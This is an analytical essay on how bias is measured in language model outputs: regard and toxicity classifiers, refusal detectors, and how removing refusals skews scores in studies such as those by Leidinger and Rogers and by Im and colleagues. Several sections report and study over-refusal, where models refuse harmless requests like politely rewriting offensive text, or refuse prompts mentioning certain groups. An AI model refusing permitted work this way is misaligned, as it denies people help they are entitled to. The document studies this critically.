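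The outputs would need separate ratings for each model, preferably of one randomly chosen output per prompt. With both sets of ratings, the correlation across models would no longer depend on Perspective, but it would still compare tuned models with untuned ones. A stronger test would be to remove only the information about the prompt's toxicity from a single model, check that it still writes normally, and have people rate its outputs.

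## Regard scores after refusals have been removed

Some researchers who study how a model portrays people first discard the replies in which it declined to answer, which portray nobody. A refusal detector chooses what to discard, so both its mistakes and the model's own pattern of refusing affect every score calculated from the remaining replies. This is selection by score, as in RealToxicityPrompts, except that the missing texts are the model's own replies.

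### The sentences behind the regard classifier

To build the regard classifier, Sheng and colleagues wrote ten sentence openings, five about respect ("XYZ was known for") and five about occupations ("XYZ had a job as"). They replaced XYZ with a woman, a man, or a Black, White, gay or straight person, and had language models complete the sentences. They then put XYZ back in place of the group's name in 360 of the results, so that the name could not influence the people labelling them.

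Three people labelled each sentence for sentiment and for regard. For regard, they judged how most people would see XYZ. Being murdered by a neighbour does not affect regard for XYZ, because it does not reflect on XYZ's character, but behaving like a criminal does. The annotators' agreement on positive, neutral and negative labels was 0.67 for regard and 0.60 for sentiment, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

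Sheng and colleagues kept 302 sentences with a clear majority label, using 212 for training, 60 for development and 30 for the final test. Their best classifier labelled 78% to 79% of the test sentences correctly, over 20 points more than a sentiment tool used for the same purpose, so it had learned more than tone. But with only 30 test sentences, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 62% to 90%. *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a later version, in which three classifiers vote, reached 80% on test data.

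Masking kept the annotators' opinions of a group out of the labels, but it doesn't stop a group's name from affecting the score of a new text. If a researcher leaves the names in, they may affect the regard classifier's scores as they do those of toxicity classifiers.

Newer models also write about subjects that the labelled sentences did not cover. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, had eleven models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families continue Wikipedia sentences, then scored the results for regard, sentiment and toxicity. They advise caution about regard scores for religion, political ideology and profession, where the metric's validity is untested. Texts about atheism scored 0.72 to 1.02 lower on regard than texts about Christianity, while no gap between racial groups exceeded 0.10. The models may write that unfavourably about atheism,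 or the classifier may score texts about doctrines inaccurately, since the labelled sentences all described a person.

### Why sentiment is a weak explanation of regard

Suppose a study finds that replies about one group score low on regard, and attributes this to their negative tone, as measured by a sentiment classifier. Because both classifiers score the same words, "kindness" raises both scores and "criminal" lowers both, so the sentiment score mostly repeats what the regard score has already measured. It doesn't explain why the model chose those words. If both classifiers make the same error on a word, their scores will agree but both will be wrong.

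The overlap is largest in sentences about respect because they contain more adjectives, which usually convey both tone and esteem. A sentence that mentions someone's occupation can lower people's regard for them without using any emotional language.

The correlations between people's sentiment and regard labels, 0.95 for respect and 0.70 for occupations, are probably higher than they would be for ordinary output, because Sheng and colleagues left out sentences that VADER, a rule-based sentiment tool, rated neutral. For each completed opening, they took three sentences that VADER rated positive and three that it rated negative. Suppose VADER rates half of all sentences neutral, a quarter positive and a quarter negative, and its ratings are linearly related to regard, with a correlation of 0.50. Among equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, with no neutral ones, the correlation would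 be 0.63.

The choice also kept degrading sentences that VADER rated neutral out of the training data, so the classifier could not learn from the kind of sentence that regard was meant to catch.

Sentiment and regard do give different results in newer text. In Weeber and colleagues' results, sentiment was slightly higher for African Americans than for European Americans in all eleven models, by 0.01 to 0.03. Regard was significantly lower in three models, significantly higher in one and not significantly different in the other seven. Toxicity was significantly higher in nine. A researcher could therefore reach three different conclusions about the same texts, depending on the measure, and an explanation based on sentiment would predict the wrong direction for regard in some models.

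### Four scores for seven models

Leidinger and Rogers (2024), in *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, measured regard along with refusal, toxicity and sentiment. They adapted a method from search engine research that tests how a search box completes questions about groups of people. They combined 12 openings, such as "Why are" and "What should", with over 170 groups, and gave each prompt to seven chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model replied to each prompt in up to 20 tokens, once without a safety prompt and once with one, which was an instruction to avoid harmful or prejudiced content and to promote fairness and positivity.

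Leidinger and Rogers used two refusal detectors. The phrase detector flags a reply that begins with one of a long list of phrases. The inference detector is a language model trained to classify whether one statement follows from another. They dropped every reply that the phrase detector flagged before calculating toxicity, sentiment and regard, so that refusals would not skew those scores. The regard score is the classifier's average probability that a reply is positive, on a scale of 0 to 100.

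The experimenters asked every model the same questions with and without the safety prompt, so comparing all the replies would be fair. Dropping refusals afterwards makes the comparison unfair, because the safety prompt influences which replies remain.

The table shows the scores without and with the safety prompt. The last column shows the scores recalculated with each dropped reply counted as 0, meaning no positive regard.

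| Model | Replies dropped | Regard as reported | Regard if dropped replies count as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 71.6% → 98.7% | 29.4 → 81.2 | 8.3 → 1.1 |
| Mistral | 62.0% → 45.2% | 21.8 → 42.1 | 8.3 → 23.1 |
| Qwen1.5 | 40.4% → 26.6% | 30.9 → 39.6 | 18.4 → 29.0 |
| Starling | 7.0% → 24.3% | 40.9 → 47.7 | 38.0 → 36.1 |
| Zephyr | 18.3% → 15.6% | 27.0 → 33.7 | 22.0 → 28.5 |
| Sailor | 8.4% → 9.5% | 36.2 → 26.8 | 33.2 → 24.3 |
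| Falcon | 0% → 0% | 12.4 → 7.3 | 12.4 → 7.3 |

For Llama-2 and Starling, the safety prompt raises regard by one calculation and lowers it by the other. Both are valid, but the reported score covers only the replies left after refusals are removed, while the last column measures how much favourable portrayal a user gets per question. A reader who sees only the reported score could easily mistake it for the per-question measure.

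### The 27 replies behind Llama-2's score

Llama-2's regard score of 81.24 with the safety prompt is by far the highest in the study, but it is based on only about 27 replies. Leidinger and Rogers report a total of 4,176 replies per model. This total seems to cover both conditions, because every percentage from the phrase detector matches a whole number of replies out of 2,088. The detector flagged 98.71% of the replies with the safety prompt, leaving about 27. If the total applied to each condition, about 54 would remain.

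Chance is unlikely to explain a rise from 29 to 81, because the standard error would be at most 8 points even if the 27 scores varied as much as possible. However, the 27 replies are not a random sample of what Llama-2 writes.

Selection alone could produce the whole rise. Without the safety prompt, 593 replies remained, with regard scores totaling about 17,400 points. Twenty-seven replies averaging 81.24 total only about 2,200 points, so Llama-2 could have written the same 27 replies in both conditions, with the safety prompt only removing the other 566. If nothing is assumed about the dropped replies, the average for all 2,088 replies could be anywhere between 1 and 99.8.

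The toxicity results for the same replies suggest the opposite. The classifier flagged one of the 593 replies without the safety prompt (0.2%) and two of the 27 with it (7.4%). Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but a reader could use these 27 replies to argue either that the safety prompt makes Llama-2 more respectful or that it makes the model more toxic.

Leidinger and Rogers were aware of the problem and left scores out of their figures where more than 90% of replies were refusals, although the 81.24 remains in their table of results. In the text, they single out Mistral, not Llama-2, for its rise in regard. The 90% limit still allows very small samples. Their sexual orientation category has ten groups and therefore 120 prompts, so a score in a figure could rest on 12 replies.

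Mistral's rise is better supported. Its refusals fell, so the number of scored replies grew from 793 to 1,145. If the first 793 had kept their average of 21.8, the additional 352 would need to average about 88 to bring the overall average to 42.1. That is possible but unlikely, so the safety prompt probably did make many of Mistral's answers more positive. Because the prompt included an instruction to be positive, the increase may reflect a friendlier style more than higher regard for the groups.

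Removing refusals can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose a model would respond negatively to half the questions about each of two groups, but it refuses 80% of those questions for the first group and 20% for the second. It answers all the rest. Among the remaining replies, 17% are negative for the first group and 44% for the second. The extra protection for the first group matters to users, but the model's underlying portrayal of the two groups is the same. In Leidinger and Rogers' study, several models consistently refused prompts containing the word "gay" but seldom refused those about bisexual or asexual people, so their regard scores for these groups come from differently selected replies.

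### When two refusal detectors disagree

How many replies remain depends heavily on the detector. The phrase detector and the inference detector agreed on 76.93% of replies, which sounds high, but two detectors would often agree by chance when most replies are not refusals. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement).

Averaged over the seven models and both conditions, the phrase detector flagged 30.5% of replies and the inference detector 28.2%. If they had flagged replies independently at those rates, they would have agreed on

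0.305 × 0.282 + 0.695 × 0.718 = 58.5%

of them. Kappa is therefore (0.769 - 0.585) / (1 - 0.585) = 0.44. The detectors achieved 44% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance, which researchers usually call moderate. The similar overall rates hide how often they disagreed about individual replies. The inference detector confirmed only about 58% of the refusals that the phrase detector removed.

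For Llama-2, adding the safety prompt raised the refusal rate from 71.60% to 98.71% according to the phrase detector, but lowered it from 71.89% to 51.25% according to the inference detector. The inference detector classified 1,018 of the replies with the safety prompt as answers, and at most 27 of these contributed to the regard score.

The list of phrases explains some of this. It includes "Hello!", "I'm happy to help", "It is important", "the reason" and "There are many misconceptions". A greeting takes up much of a 20-token reply, so counting such a reply as a failure to complete the question is defensible. But "the reason" can introduce a stereotype, and "There are many misconceptions" can introduce an objection to one. Removing replies that state stereotypes raises the regard score, while removing objections probably lowers it, so the net effect is hard to predict.

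The phrase detector also treats the models unequally because it checks only how a reply begins. Falcon often completed a stereotype and then apologised for it. The phrase detector flagged none of Falcon's replies, while the inference detector flagged 29.36% of those given without the safety prompt. Falcon's apologies therefore count towards its regard score, while Llama-2's do not.

Neither detector is a reliable standard for judging the other. People would have to label a random sample of replies, including some that the phrase detector dropped, to determine which were refusals.

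### How missed refusals leak into the regard score

A refusal that the detector misses stays in the data, and the regard classifier scores its polite wording as if it described the group. Suppose a model gives 200 real answers with an average regard of 30. The detector also misses 100 refusals, which consist of stock phrases about respect and dignity and score 90. The average is then

(200 × 30 + 100 × 90) / 300 = 50.

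The regard score has risen by 20 points, although no answer has changed.

In general, if real answers average A, missed refusals average S, and missed refusals make up a share m of the scored replies, the measured score is

A + m(S - A).

The share m depends on both how often the model refuses and how good the detector is. The next table assumes a detector that misses 2% of refusals and never flags a real answer, with A = 30 and S = 90 as before.

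| Refusal rate | Missed refusals as a share of scored replies | Measured regard |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 30.1 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 31.2 |
| 90% | 15.3% | 39.2 |
| 99% | 66.4% | 69.9 |

The real answers are equally favourable in every row. A researcher who compared these four models would still find that models that refuse more have higher regard scores, and might conclude that cautious models describe people more favourably. But the refusal detector would have produced both the refusal rates used to explain the difference in scores and, by missing some refusals, the difference itself.

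Leakage on this scale could account for Llama-2's score. If its real answers still averaged 29.38 with the safety prompt and missed refusals scored 90, about 23 missed refusals among the 27 replies would bring the average to 81. The detector would then have missed only 1.1% of all refusals. The averages can't show whether this happened, but reading the 27 short replies would, and it would take only a few minutes.

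Leakage can also lower a regard score. A missed refusal might score below the real answers if it repeats the stereotype to reject it, or if it contains words like "harmful" and "offensive". Researchers would need to score a sample of known refusals to learn whether leakage raises or lowers scores for a particular classifier.

### Subtracting the score of a reference text

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, offer a partial remedy. They had two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, complete the openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user claimed to be Black, White or Singaporean. In others, the instruction was in African-American English, Singaporean English or standard English, with no stated identity. Haq and Saldías scored both the model's reply and Wikipedia's own text for negative regard, then subtracted:

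regard gap = negative regard of the reply - negative regard of the reference.

A sentence about a politician's conviction will score as negative whoever writes it. Subtracting the Wikipedia score removes this effect, so the gap reflects how much more or less negative the reply is than Wikipedia.

Subtracting the reference's score from the reply's score also removes some of the classifier's errors, because it subtracts the reference's error from the reply's error. If the classifier adds 0.2 to every text that names a certain religion, and both texts name it, the 0.2 cancels out. Errors caused by the shared subject, or by names that appear in both texts, can cancel in the same way.

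Subtracting the reference's score from the reply's cancels their shared errors completely only if those errors add the same amount to both scores. A classifier's probability can't exceed 1, so a cue that raises one score from 0.50 to 0.73 might raise another only from 0.90 to 0.96. Subtraction also adds the reference's own errors to the gap between the scores. If the errors for the two texts have equal variance, the gap has less error than the reply's score alone only if the errors have a correlation above 0.5.

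Subtracting Wikipedia's score from each reply's score can also reduce the distortion caused by removing refusals. Suppose half the prompts concern harsh subjects, for which Wikipedia's negative regard is 0.6, and half concern mild ones, for which it is 0.1. A model's replies always match Wikipedia exactly, but the model answers every prompt for one type of user and refuses half of the harsh prompts for another. With refusals removed, the average negative regard is 0.35 for the first type of user and 0.27 for the second, even though both get the same reply whenever the model answers. The average difference between the replies' scores and Wikipedia's is 0 for both.

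Leaving out refusals works only if the refused replies would have been as close to the reference as the others. If a model tends to refuse when it would have written something worse than Wikipedia, the gap will look better for the users it refuses more often. Haq and Saldías did not score refused replies and acknowledge that this introduces survivorship bias. Gemma's refusal rate ranged from 0.8% for Singaporean English to 28.9% for users who said they were Black. In nearly all of these refusals, Gemma asked for the rest of the sentence rather than objecting to the subject.

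The keyword detector probably left few refusals in the data. In a check of 504 replies, it made no false flags and found 98.5% of refusals. But a third of the checked replies had been flagged, compared with 7% of all replies, so the check overstates the share of refusals the detector found. If the two or three misses were all among the 168 unflagged Gemma replies, the detector missed roughly 170 refusals in the full data and found about 91%.

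Subtraction also cannot remove an error caused by words that appear only in the reply. Gaps were slightly lower for users who said they were Black or Singaporean than for White users, by 0.005 and 0.008 respectively. Haq and Saldías interpret this as the model sanitizing its answers when a user states such an identity. However, one of Gemma's replies to a Black user about anarchism in Algeria ended with "Good luck with your sales work", because the user had also mentioned working in sales. If pleasantries like this lowered the negative score by 0.1 and were 5 percentage points more common in replies to Black users, they would produce the entire 0.005 difference. Wikipedia contains no such phrases, so subtracting the reference score would not cancel their effect.

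Removing closing pleasantries before scoring would test this explanation. The effect of missing replies would also be easy to test. Haq and Saldías analysed the regard gaps of both models together, but the same regression could be run on Qwen's replies alone, since Qwen refused nothing. Leidinger and Rogers could not subtract a reference score, because an opening such as "Why are older women" has no standard completion.

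## Explaining refusals by the toxicity of the prompt

Leidinger and Rogers removed refusals to score the remaining replies. Other researchers study the refusals themselves and ask which prompts provoke them. The prompt's toxicity is an obvious possible cause, since developers train models to decline hateful requests. To test this, researchers need a refusal detector for the replies and a toxicity classifier for the prompts. These are usually different programs that read different texts, so they are less likely to share errors than one classifier that rates both prompt and reply. But a word in the prompt can still affect both scores.

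### Which questions ChatGPT refused in 2023

Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, sent ChatGPT political prompts and questions from the website Quora, then labelled 1,706 of its replies by hand. They used these labels to train a classifier that identified refusals with 96.5% accuracy. This classifier labelled the replies to another 10,000 Quora questions, and they used its labels to train a second classifier, which predicts from the question alone whether ChatGPT will refuse. The second classifier was correct on 75.9% of 985 hand-labelled questions. ChatGPT had answered about 69% of them, so a classifier that always predicted an answer would have been nearly as accurate.

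In the machine-labelled data, the words that best predicted a refusal included "trump", "muslims", "indians", "girls" and "stupid". Reuter and Schulze concluded that negative generalisations about groups are among the strongest predictors of refusal. They may be right, but these words could also have affected the refusal labels, because refusals often repeat the topic of the prompt. When they asked for a joke about women, ChatGPT replied that jokes "derogatory towards women" were not appropriate. A classifier that learns from such replies may treat the word "women" as a sign of refusal. It would then wrongly flag some ordinary answers about women, and the second classifier would learn to predict that ChatGPT refuses questions about women.

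An accuracy of 96.5% doesn't rule this out. Suppose a word appears in 5% of questions, and ChatGPT answers 70% of those. If the refusal classifier mislabelled all of these answers as refusals and made no other mistakes, its accuracy would still be 96.5%, but the measured refusal rate for questions with that word would be 100% instead of 30%. The real effect is probably much smaller, because the strongest signs of refusal were phrases such as "cannot" and "sorry". Reuter and Schulze could estimate it by checking whether the same words predict refusal in the 985 hand-labelled questions.

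The definition of refusal may matter more. Of the 646 replies hand-labelled as refusals, 300 were not outright refusals. In 215 of these, ChatGPT answered a more acceptable question, and in 61 it contradicted an assumption in the question. If someone asks why a group is stupid and ChatGPT replies that it isn't, the reply counts as a refusal. Insults and group names therefore predict refusal partly because questions with them often contain an assumption that ChatGPT can contradict.

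### Refusals to rewrite hateful text

A more recent study, *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, January 2026), measures toxicity directly. The researchers asked nine models to rewrite hateful or offensive texts politely without changing their meaning. The request is harmless, so they counted every refusal as false. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and seven open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. Newer models have since replaced all nine. The English texts came from three datasets: Davidson (about 20,000 texts), ParaDetox (15,000) and HateXplain (12,000). The researchers left out texts that annotators had labelled neutral or normal.

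An LLM judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, labelled the replies. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% for Qwen3 30B on Davidson to 32.5% for Mixtral on HateXplain. These rates include partial refusals, in which the model rewrote the text but added moral advice. Im and colleagues then scored the original texts with the Detoxify classifier unbiased-toxic-roberta and compared the average score of the refused texts with that of the whole dataset.

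The refused texts scored higher in 24 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were Mistral on Davidson, and Mistral and Gemma 2 on ParaDetox. On Davidson, the texts Mistral refused scored 0.8394 and the dataset scored 0.8405, a difference well within chance. On ParaDetox, the refused texts still scored 0.91 for Mistral and 0.86 for Gemma 2. Im and colleagues concluded that models tend to refuse inputs with higher "semantic toxicity", and that swear words play a smaller role.

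The first part of that conclusion depends on what a toxicity score means in a dataset where people have already labelled every text offensive or hateful. A low score there often means the classifier missed something people noticed. The refused texts may be more toxic than the others, or their toxicity may be easier for software to detect.

Im and colleagues base their conclusion about swear words on the share of refused texts that contain one, which was about 50% on Davidson, 60% on ParaDetox and 20% on HateXplain. They don't compare these shares with the share of all texts in each dataset that contain a swear word, and without that comparison the figures are not informative. For example, if 20% of refused texts contain a swear word, swear words are more common among refused texts only if fewer than 20% of all texts contain one.

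| Share of all texts with a swear word | Refusal rate with a swear word | Refusal rate without |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 11% |
| 20% | 12% | 12% |
| 40% | 6% | 16% |

The same 20% is compatible with swear words doubling the refusal rate, having no effect or being associated with fewer refusals.

Errors by the judge, Phi-4, add further uncertainty. Im and colleagues had two people label 200 replies, half of which Phi-4 had flagged as refusals, and Phi-4 matched the human consensus on 87% of them. The effect of the 26 errors depends on how many were false flags and how many were misses, because unflagged replies are far more common in the full data than in the sample. GPT-4o mini's measured refusal rate on HateXplain was 11.8%. At the sample's error rates, the true rate would be about 9% if all 26 errors were false flags and about 35% if all were misses.

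The errors could also depend on the input. A faithful rewrite of a very hateful text may still express a harsh judgement, and Phi-4 was instructed to look for judgmental language as well as moral advice. If it mistook some of those rewrites for partial refusals, texts with higher toxicity would seem to cause more refusals even if the models treated all the texts alike.

Phi-4 also labelled which groups each text targeted, so the same model supplied both the outcome and the explanation in that analysis. Nationality's share of the labels was 1.63 times as large among refused texts as in the whole data, and religion's was 1.49 times as large. If Phi-4 is more likely to label a reply as moral advice when the reply mentions a religion, that tendency could account for some of religion's larger share.

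### Toxicity or the words that signal it

Unitary, the company that made Detoxify, acknowledges that its classifiers respond strongly to single words. In Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, the sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.70% for toxicity, but only 0.05% without the word "stupid". Unitary warns that insults and swear words are likely to raise the score regardless of the writer's intent, even in the version that Im and colleagues used, which it trained to be less biased against groups. The model's documentation, Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta*, lists the nine identities labeled for that training, which include Christian, Jewish and Muslim but no nationality or political view. The training may therefore have done little to reduce bias based on nationality, the category most overrepresented among the refusals.

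Language models respond to single words too. *Which Words a Model Fears* found, in experiments on eight small and medium-sized open models, that appending an unrelated harmful word to a prompt raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points. Vocabulary alone doesn't explain this increase, because a model may read the added word as part of the request. In one test with ten such words, 98.6% of the refusals addressed the added word as something the user had asked about. Replacing a word with a harmless synonym is a cleaner test because it keeps the meaning. On harmless prompts that a model had refused, replacing one well-chosen word this way lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. The paper therefore recommends that safety evaluations control for vocabulary.

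A toxicity score could predict refusals only because the classifier and the refusing model react to the same words. Let X be a text's true toxicity, and let C be 1 if it contains a certain swear word and 0 if not. The score S and the probability of refusal R are

S = X + pC + e

R = bX + gC + u,

where p is the amount by which the word inflates the score, b is the effect of toxicity on refusal, and g is the effect of the word itself. If e and u are unrelated to each other and to everything else, then

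cov(S, R) = b Var(X) + pg Var(C) + (g + pb) cov(X, C).

If toxicity has no effect of its own, b is zero, but the covariance can still be positive. The term pg Var(C) resembles pq Var(C) in the formula for a common cue, except that g is a real effect on the model's behavior, while q was an error in the outcome score. Perfect refusal labels would therefore not remove pg Var(C). The model does refuse texts containing the word more often, but because of the word rather than their toxicity.

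For example, suppose half the texts contain a swear word. Their average toxicity score is 0.95 and the model refuses 20% of them. The other texts average 0.75, and the model refuses 10%. Two thirds of the refused texts then contain a swear word, so the refused texts average 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the whole dataset. The refused texts score higher, as in Im and colleagues' results, even if people would rate all the texts equally toxic.

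On HateXplain, swear words are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because about 80% of the refused texts contained none, yet the refused texts still scored substantially above average. Group names are a more likely cue, and Im and colleagues suggest that the dataset's many group names explain its high refusal rates.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

Replacing the classifier's scores with human toxicity ratings would largely remove p, the inflation of the score, although swear words may sway human raters too. Davidson and HateXplain already distinguish hate speech from merely offensive language, so Im and colleagues could begin by comparing refusal rates for those two labels. But human ratings would not remove g cov(X, C). If truly toxic texts contain more swear words, and models react to those words, even a perfect measure of toxicity will predict refusals.

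Pairs of texts that differ in one word can separate the two effects. To estimate g, researchers would replace a swear word with a milder one, have people confirm that both versions are equally toxic, and see whether the refusal rate changes. To estimate b, they would change the toxicity but keep the swear words and group names the same. One of Unitary's examples, "Women are not as smart as men", scores 91.41%, and deleting "not" makes it harmless. If a model refused to rewrite the original more often than the edited version, swear words and group names could not explain the difference. Researchers would need many such pairs, since a model may also react to an unusual phrase.

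The third test is to compare refused and answered texts with the same number of swear words, which makes C constant. Wang and colleagues did the reverse in their study of false flags, keeping the human label constant and varying the offensive terms. For refusals, texts with no swear words are a good place to start, and researchers could then also match texts by the groups they name. A fixed word list would be better than Phi-4 for counting swear words, because the list's errors would not depend on the judge that labels the refusals. People should still rate the toxicity, because otherwise the classifier's reactions to words not on the list would still affect the comparison.

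| Test | Expected if toxicity drives refusals | Expected if particular words do |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a swear word, same toxicity | Little change | Fewer refusals |
| Change the toxicity, same swear words and group names | More refusals of the toxic version | Little change |
| Compare texts with equal swear-word counts | Refused texts still more toxic by human rating | Little difference |

Both explanations could be partly true, and these tests would then show how much each contributes. So far, the evidence supports the narrower claim that models more often refuse texts that Detoxify rates as highly toxic.

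### Factors that the experimenter assigns

Two persona studies from 2025 avoid scoring the explanatory variable. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models to classify texts as a particular kind of person would, such as a Black or Muslim person. They used 15 personas, nine wordings and three tasks, and combined each text with ten randomly chosen pairs of persona and wording. They then regressed refusal on persona, task, wording and model. The second study, *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, told four models to speak like a persona and say something about one of 240 social groups. It used six request templates, from "say something good" to "say something toxic", and ran separate regressions for persona, social group and template. It combined every persona with every group and template, so leaving two of these factors out of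 each regression did not confound the third.

As with the coin toss that decided which prompts contained an insult, assignment protects only the explanatory variable, and the refusal detector can still bias the result. If R is the true refusal rate in some condition, s is the share of refusals that the detector finds and f is the share of answers that it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = sR + f(1 - R).

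If s and f are the same in two conditions, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (s - f), so it is too small but has the right sign as long as s is larger than f. If s differs between conditions, the detector can create a difference where none exists. Suppose a model refuses 40% of requests under each of two personas, and the detector has no false positives but finds 95% of refusals for one persona and 70% for the other. The measured refusal rates would be 38% and 28%.

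Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, found a clear case of this. They gave Llama 3.1 prompts about Americans and North Koreans, 60 of each, on matters such as housing and care. The model refused 33 of the American prompts and 58 of the North Korean ones, a ratio of 1.76. But in 20 of its refusals, all to North Korean prompts, it had written "can't" with a curly apostrophe, and the detector's original search pattern contained only a straight one. Without a correction, the detector would have found only 38 North Korean refusals, a ratio of 1.15. Even though the researchers had assigned the nationalities, this error would have hidden most of the difference.

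### Personas that change how a model refuses

A persona can change the wording of a refusal without changing how often the model refuses. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent GPT-3.5 sensitive requests from simulated users, some of whom introduced themselves first. Users who gave no introduction received more refusals with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", but not more refusals overall. When users did introduce themselves, the model more often changed the subject politely. A detector that searches for stock phrases would have made GPT-3.5 seem more willing to help users who introduced themselves.

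Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used a detector of that kind, which flags replies that begin with phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and did not check it against human labels. They acknowledge that it may miss refusals, but think the misses are spread evenly enough not to change the results. Li and colleagues' finding is a reason to doubt this, although it concerns an older model and personas of the user. The detector also flags replies that begin with "no,". Some of the prompts ask whether a certain person "would" classify a text in a certain way, so an answer that begins "No, a Muslim person would" counts as a refusal. Prompts without a persona only ask for a classification, so this error would tend to exaggerate the effect of using any persona.

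The largest differences between personas are too big for such errors to explain. In the regression, the odds of a refusal were about 13 times as high for a Black persona as for a man. If the true refusal rate were 10% for both, the detector would have to find every refusal for the Black persona and miss more than 90% for the man to produce this gap. The drop in refusals between generations of Llama models is also too large. When asked to rate offensiveness, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of prompts and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. The smaller persona effects are less certain, and a human-labelled sample for each persona would show which to trust.

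*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* uses a refusal detector trained on Qwen's replies, which raises a similar concern. The researchers preferred it to a phrase search because people confirmed 98 of 100 refusals that only the detector found. That check covered only Qwen and could not reveal refusals that both methods missed. A model told to speak like a dictator or an athlete may refuse in character, without any of the usual phrases.

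The study's scoring rule would magnify such misses, because a prompt counts as refused only if the detector flags all three replies to it. Suppose a model always refuses, and the detector finds 95% of ordinary refusals and 80% of refusals in character. If the misses are independent, the measured refusal rates are 0.95³ ≈ 86% without a persona and 0.80³ ≈ 51% with one.

This could help explain why most personas seemed to lower refusals in Qwen and Ernie. It can't explain the results for DeepSeek, where several personas raised refusals. In Qwen, the ancient dictator personas lowered refusals the most and also raised the toxicity of the remaining replies. Missed refusals would probably have lowered that toxicity, so at least part of the drop in refusals is probably real.

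### Detectors that err more for some models

When the explanatory factor is the model itself, the detector may work better on one model than another. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa, and had an LLM judge label the refusals. Three people reviewed 500 replies that the judge had labelled as refusals and found that 27.2% contained an answer. For example, a reply might contain a statement that the model had no data, followed by an estimate.

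These errors were concentrated in two models that tend to write long, hedged replies. Zahraei and colleagues relabelled the doubtful replies using a rule they had checked against the human labels. This reduced the gap between FANAR-1.9B's refusal rates on sensitive and harmless questions from 20.5 to 1.9 percentage points. For Aya-Expanse-8B, the gap fell from 27.3 to 11.6 points. The average gap over all 26 models fell only from 7.3 to 6.2 points, so the general finding still held.

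Which of two detectors finds more refusals can depend on the model being tested. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared a phrase search with LlamaGuard-3, a safety classifier, on versions of Google's Gemma. For the base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, the phrase search found refusals in 0.4% of replies and LlamaGuard-3 in 3.2%. For the fine-tuned versions, the phrase search usually found more refusals than LlamaGuard-3. A regression of refusals on fine-tuning would therefore give a larger effect with the phrase search, even though the researchers know which models they fine-tuned.

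## Comparing refusal rates between groups after adjusting for toxicity

A model may refuse more prompts about one group than about another because it treats the groups differently, or because more of the prompts about the first group are hateful. Researchers can try to rule out the second explanation by adjusting for toxicity, which means comparing the groups as if each had the same share of toxic prompts. This requires a toxicity label for every prompt, and in large benchmarks software assigns those labels. Mistakes in the labels can leave part of the original difference in place or create a new one.

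Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) made this adjustment in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, an audit of 21 open-weight models. They collected about 7.1 million responses to prompts from four benchmarks. An LLM judge, Llama-3.3-70B, labelled each response as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance, and they compared its labels with those of a second judge, Qwen-2.5-32B. A model's over-refusal rate is the share of benign prompts it refuses, and its harmful compliance rate is the share of toxic prompts it answers unsafely.

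### The adjustment

For a group C, the adjusted refusal rate is

P(refusal | C, toxic) × P(toxic) + P(refusal | C, benign) × P(benign).

The two refusal rates come from prompts about the group. The weights, P(toxic) and P(benign), are shares of the whole benchmark, so they are the same for every group. Al Hasan and Biswas then report a gap, Δ, which is the group's observed refusal rate minus its adjusted rate. Putting the formula into that definition gives

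Δ = [P(toxic | C) - P(toxic)] × [P(refusal | C, toxic) - P(refusal | C, benign)].

Δ is therefore the part of a group's refusal rate that comes from having more or fewer toxic prompts than average. It doesn't measure a difference between groups or how strongly a model protects anyone, although the caption of the audit's table describes positive values as over-protection. A model that treated every group identically would still have a positive Δ for any group with an above-average share of toxic prompts, as long as it refused toxic prompts more often than benign ones.

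The reported gaps reach 1.16 percentage points in Llama-3-8B and 2.16 in Teuken, a European model. The 1.16 is for prompts about physical disability, and the same model's gap for women is -0.96, so the adjustment changes the comparison between those two groups by 2.12 points. The 2.16 doesn't appear in the table of gaps, which covers the ToxiGen benchmark and lists 0.88 as Teuken's largest value. The tables also omit the adjusted rates, so a reader can't calculate how far apart the groups are after the adjustment.

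### Where the toxicity labels come from

*XSTest* probably has the most reliable labels. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote its 250 safe prompts by hand, then edited them as little as possible to make 200 unsafe ones. For example, a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person.

The prompts in BOLD have no toxicity labels. Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) took them from the openings of Wikipedia sentences, and the audit counts all 7,201 that it used as benign. Adjusting for toxicity therefore can't change the results on BOLD, and every model's harmful compliance rate there is zero by definition. The audit's judge also counts evasion as refusal, so some of Llama-3-8B's refusals on BOLD (2.80% of prompts) may only be requests for the rest of the sentence, as most of Gemma's were in Haq and Saldías' study.

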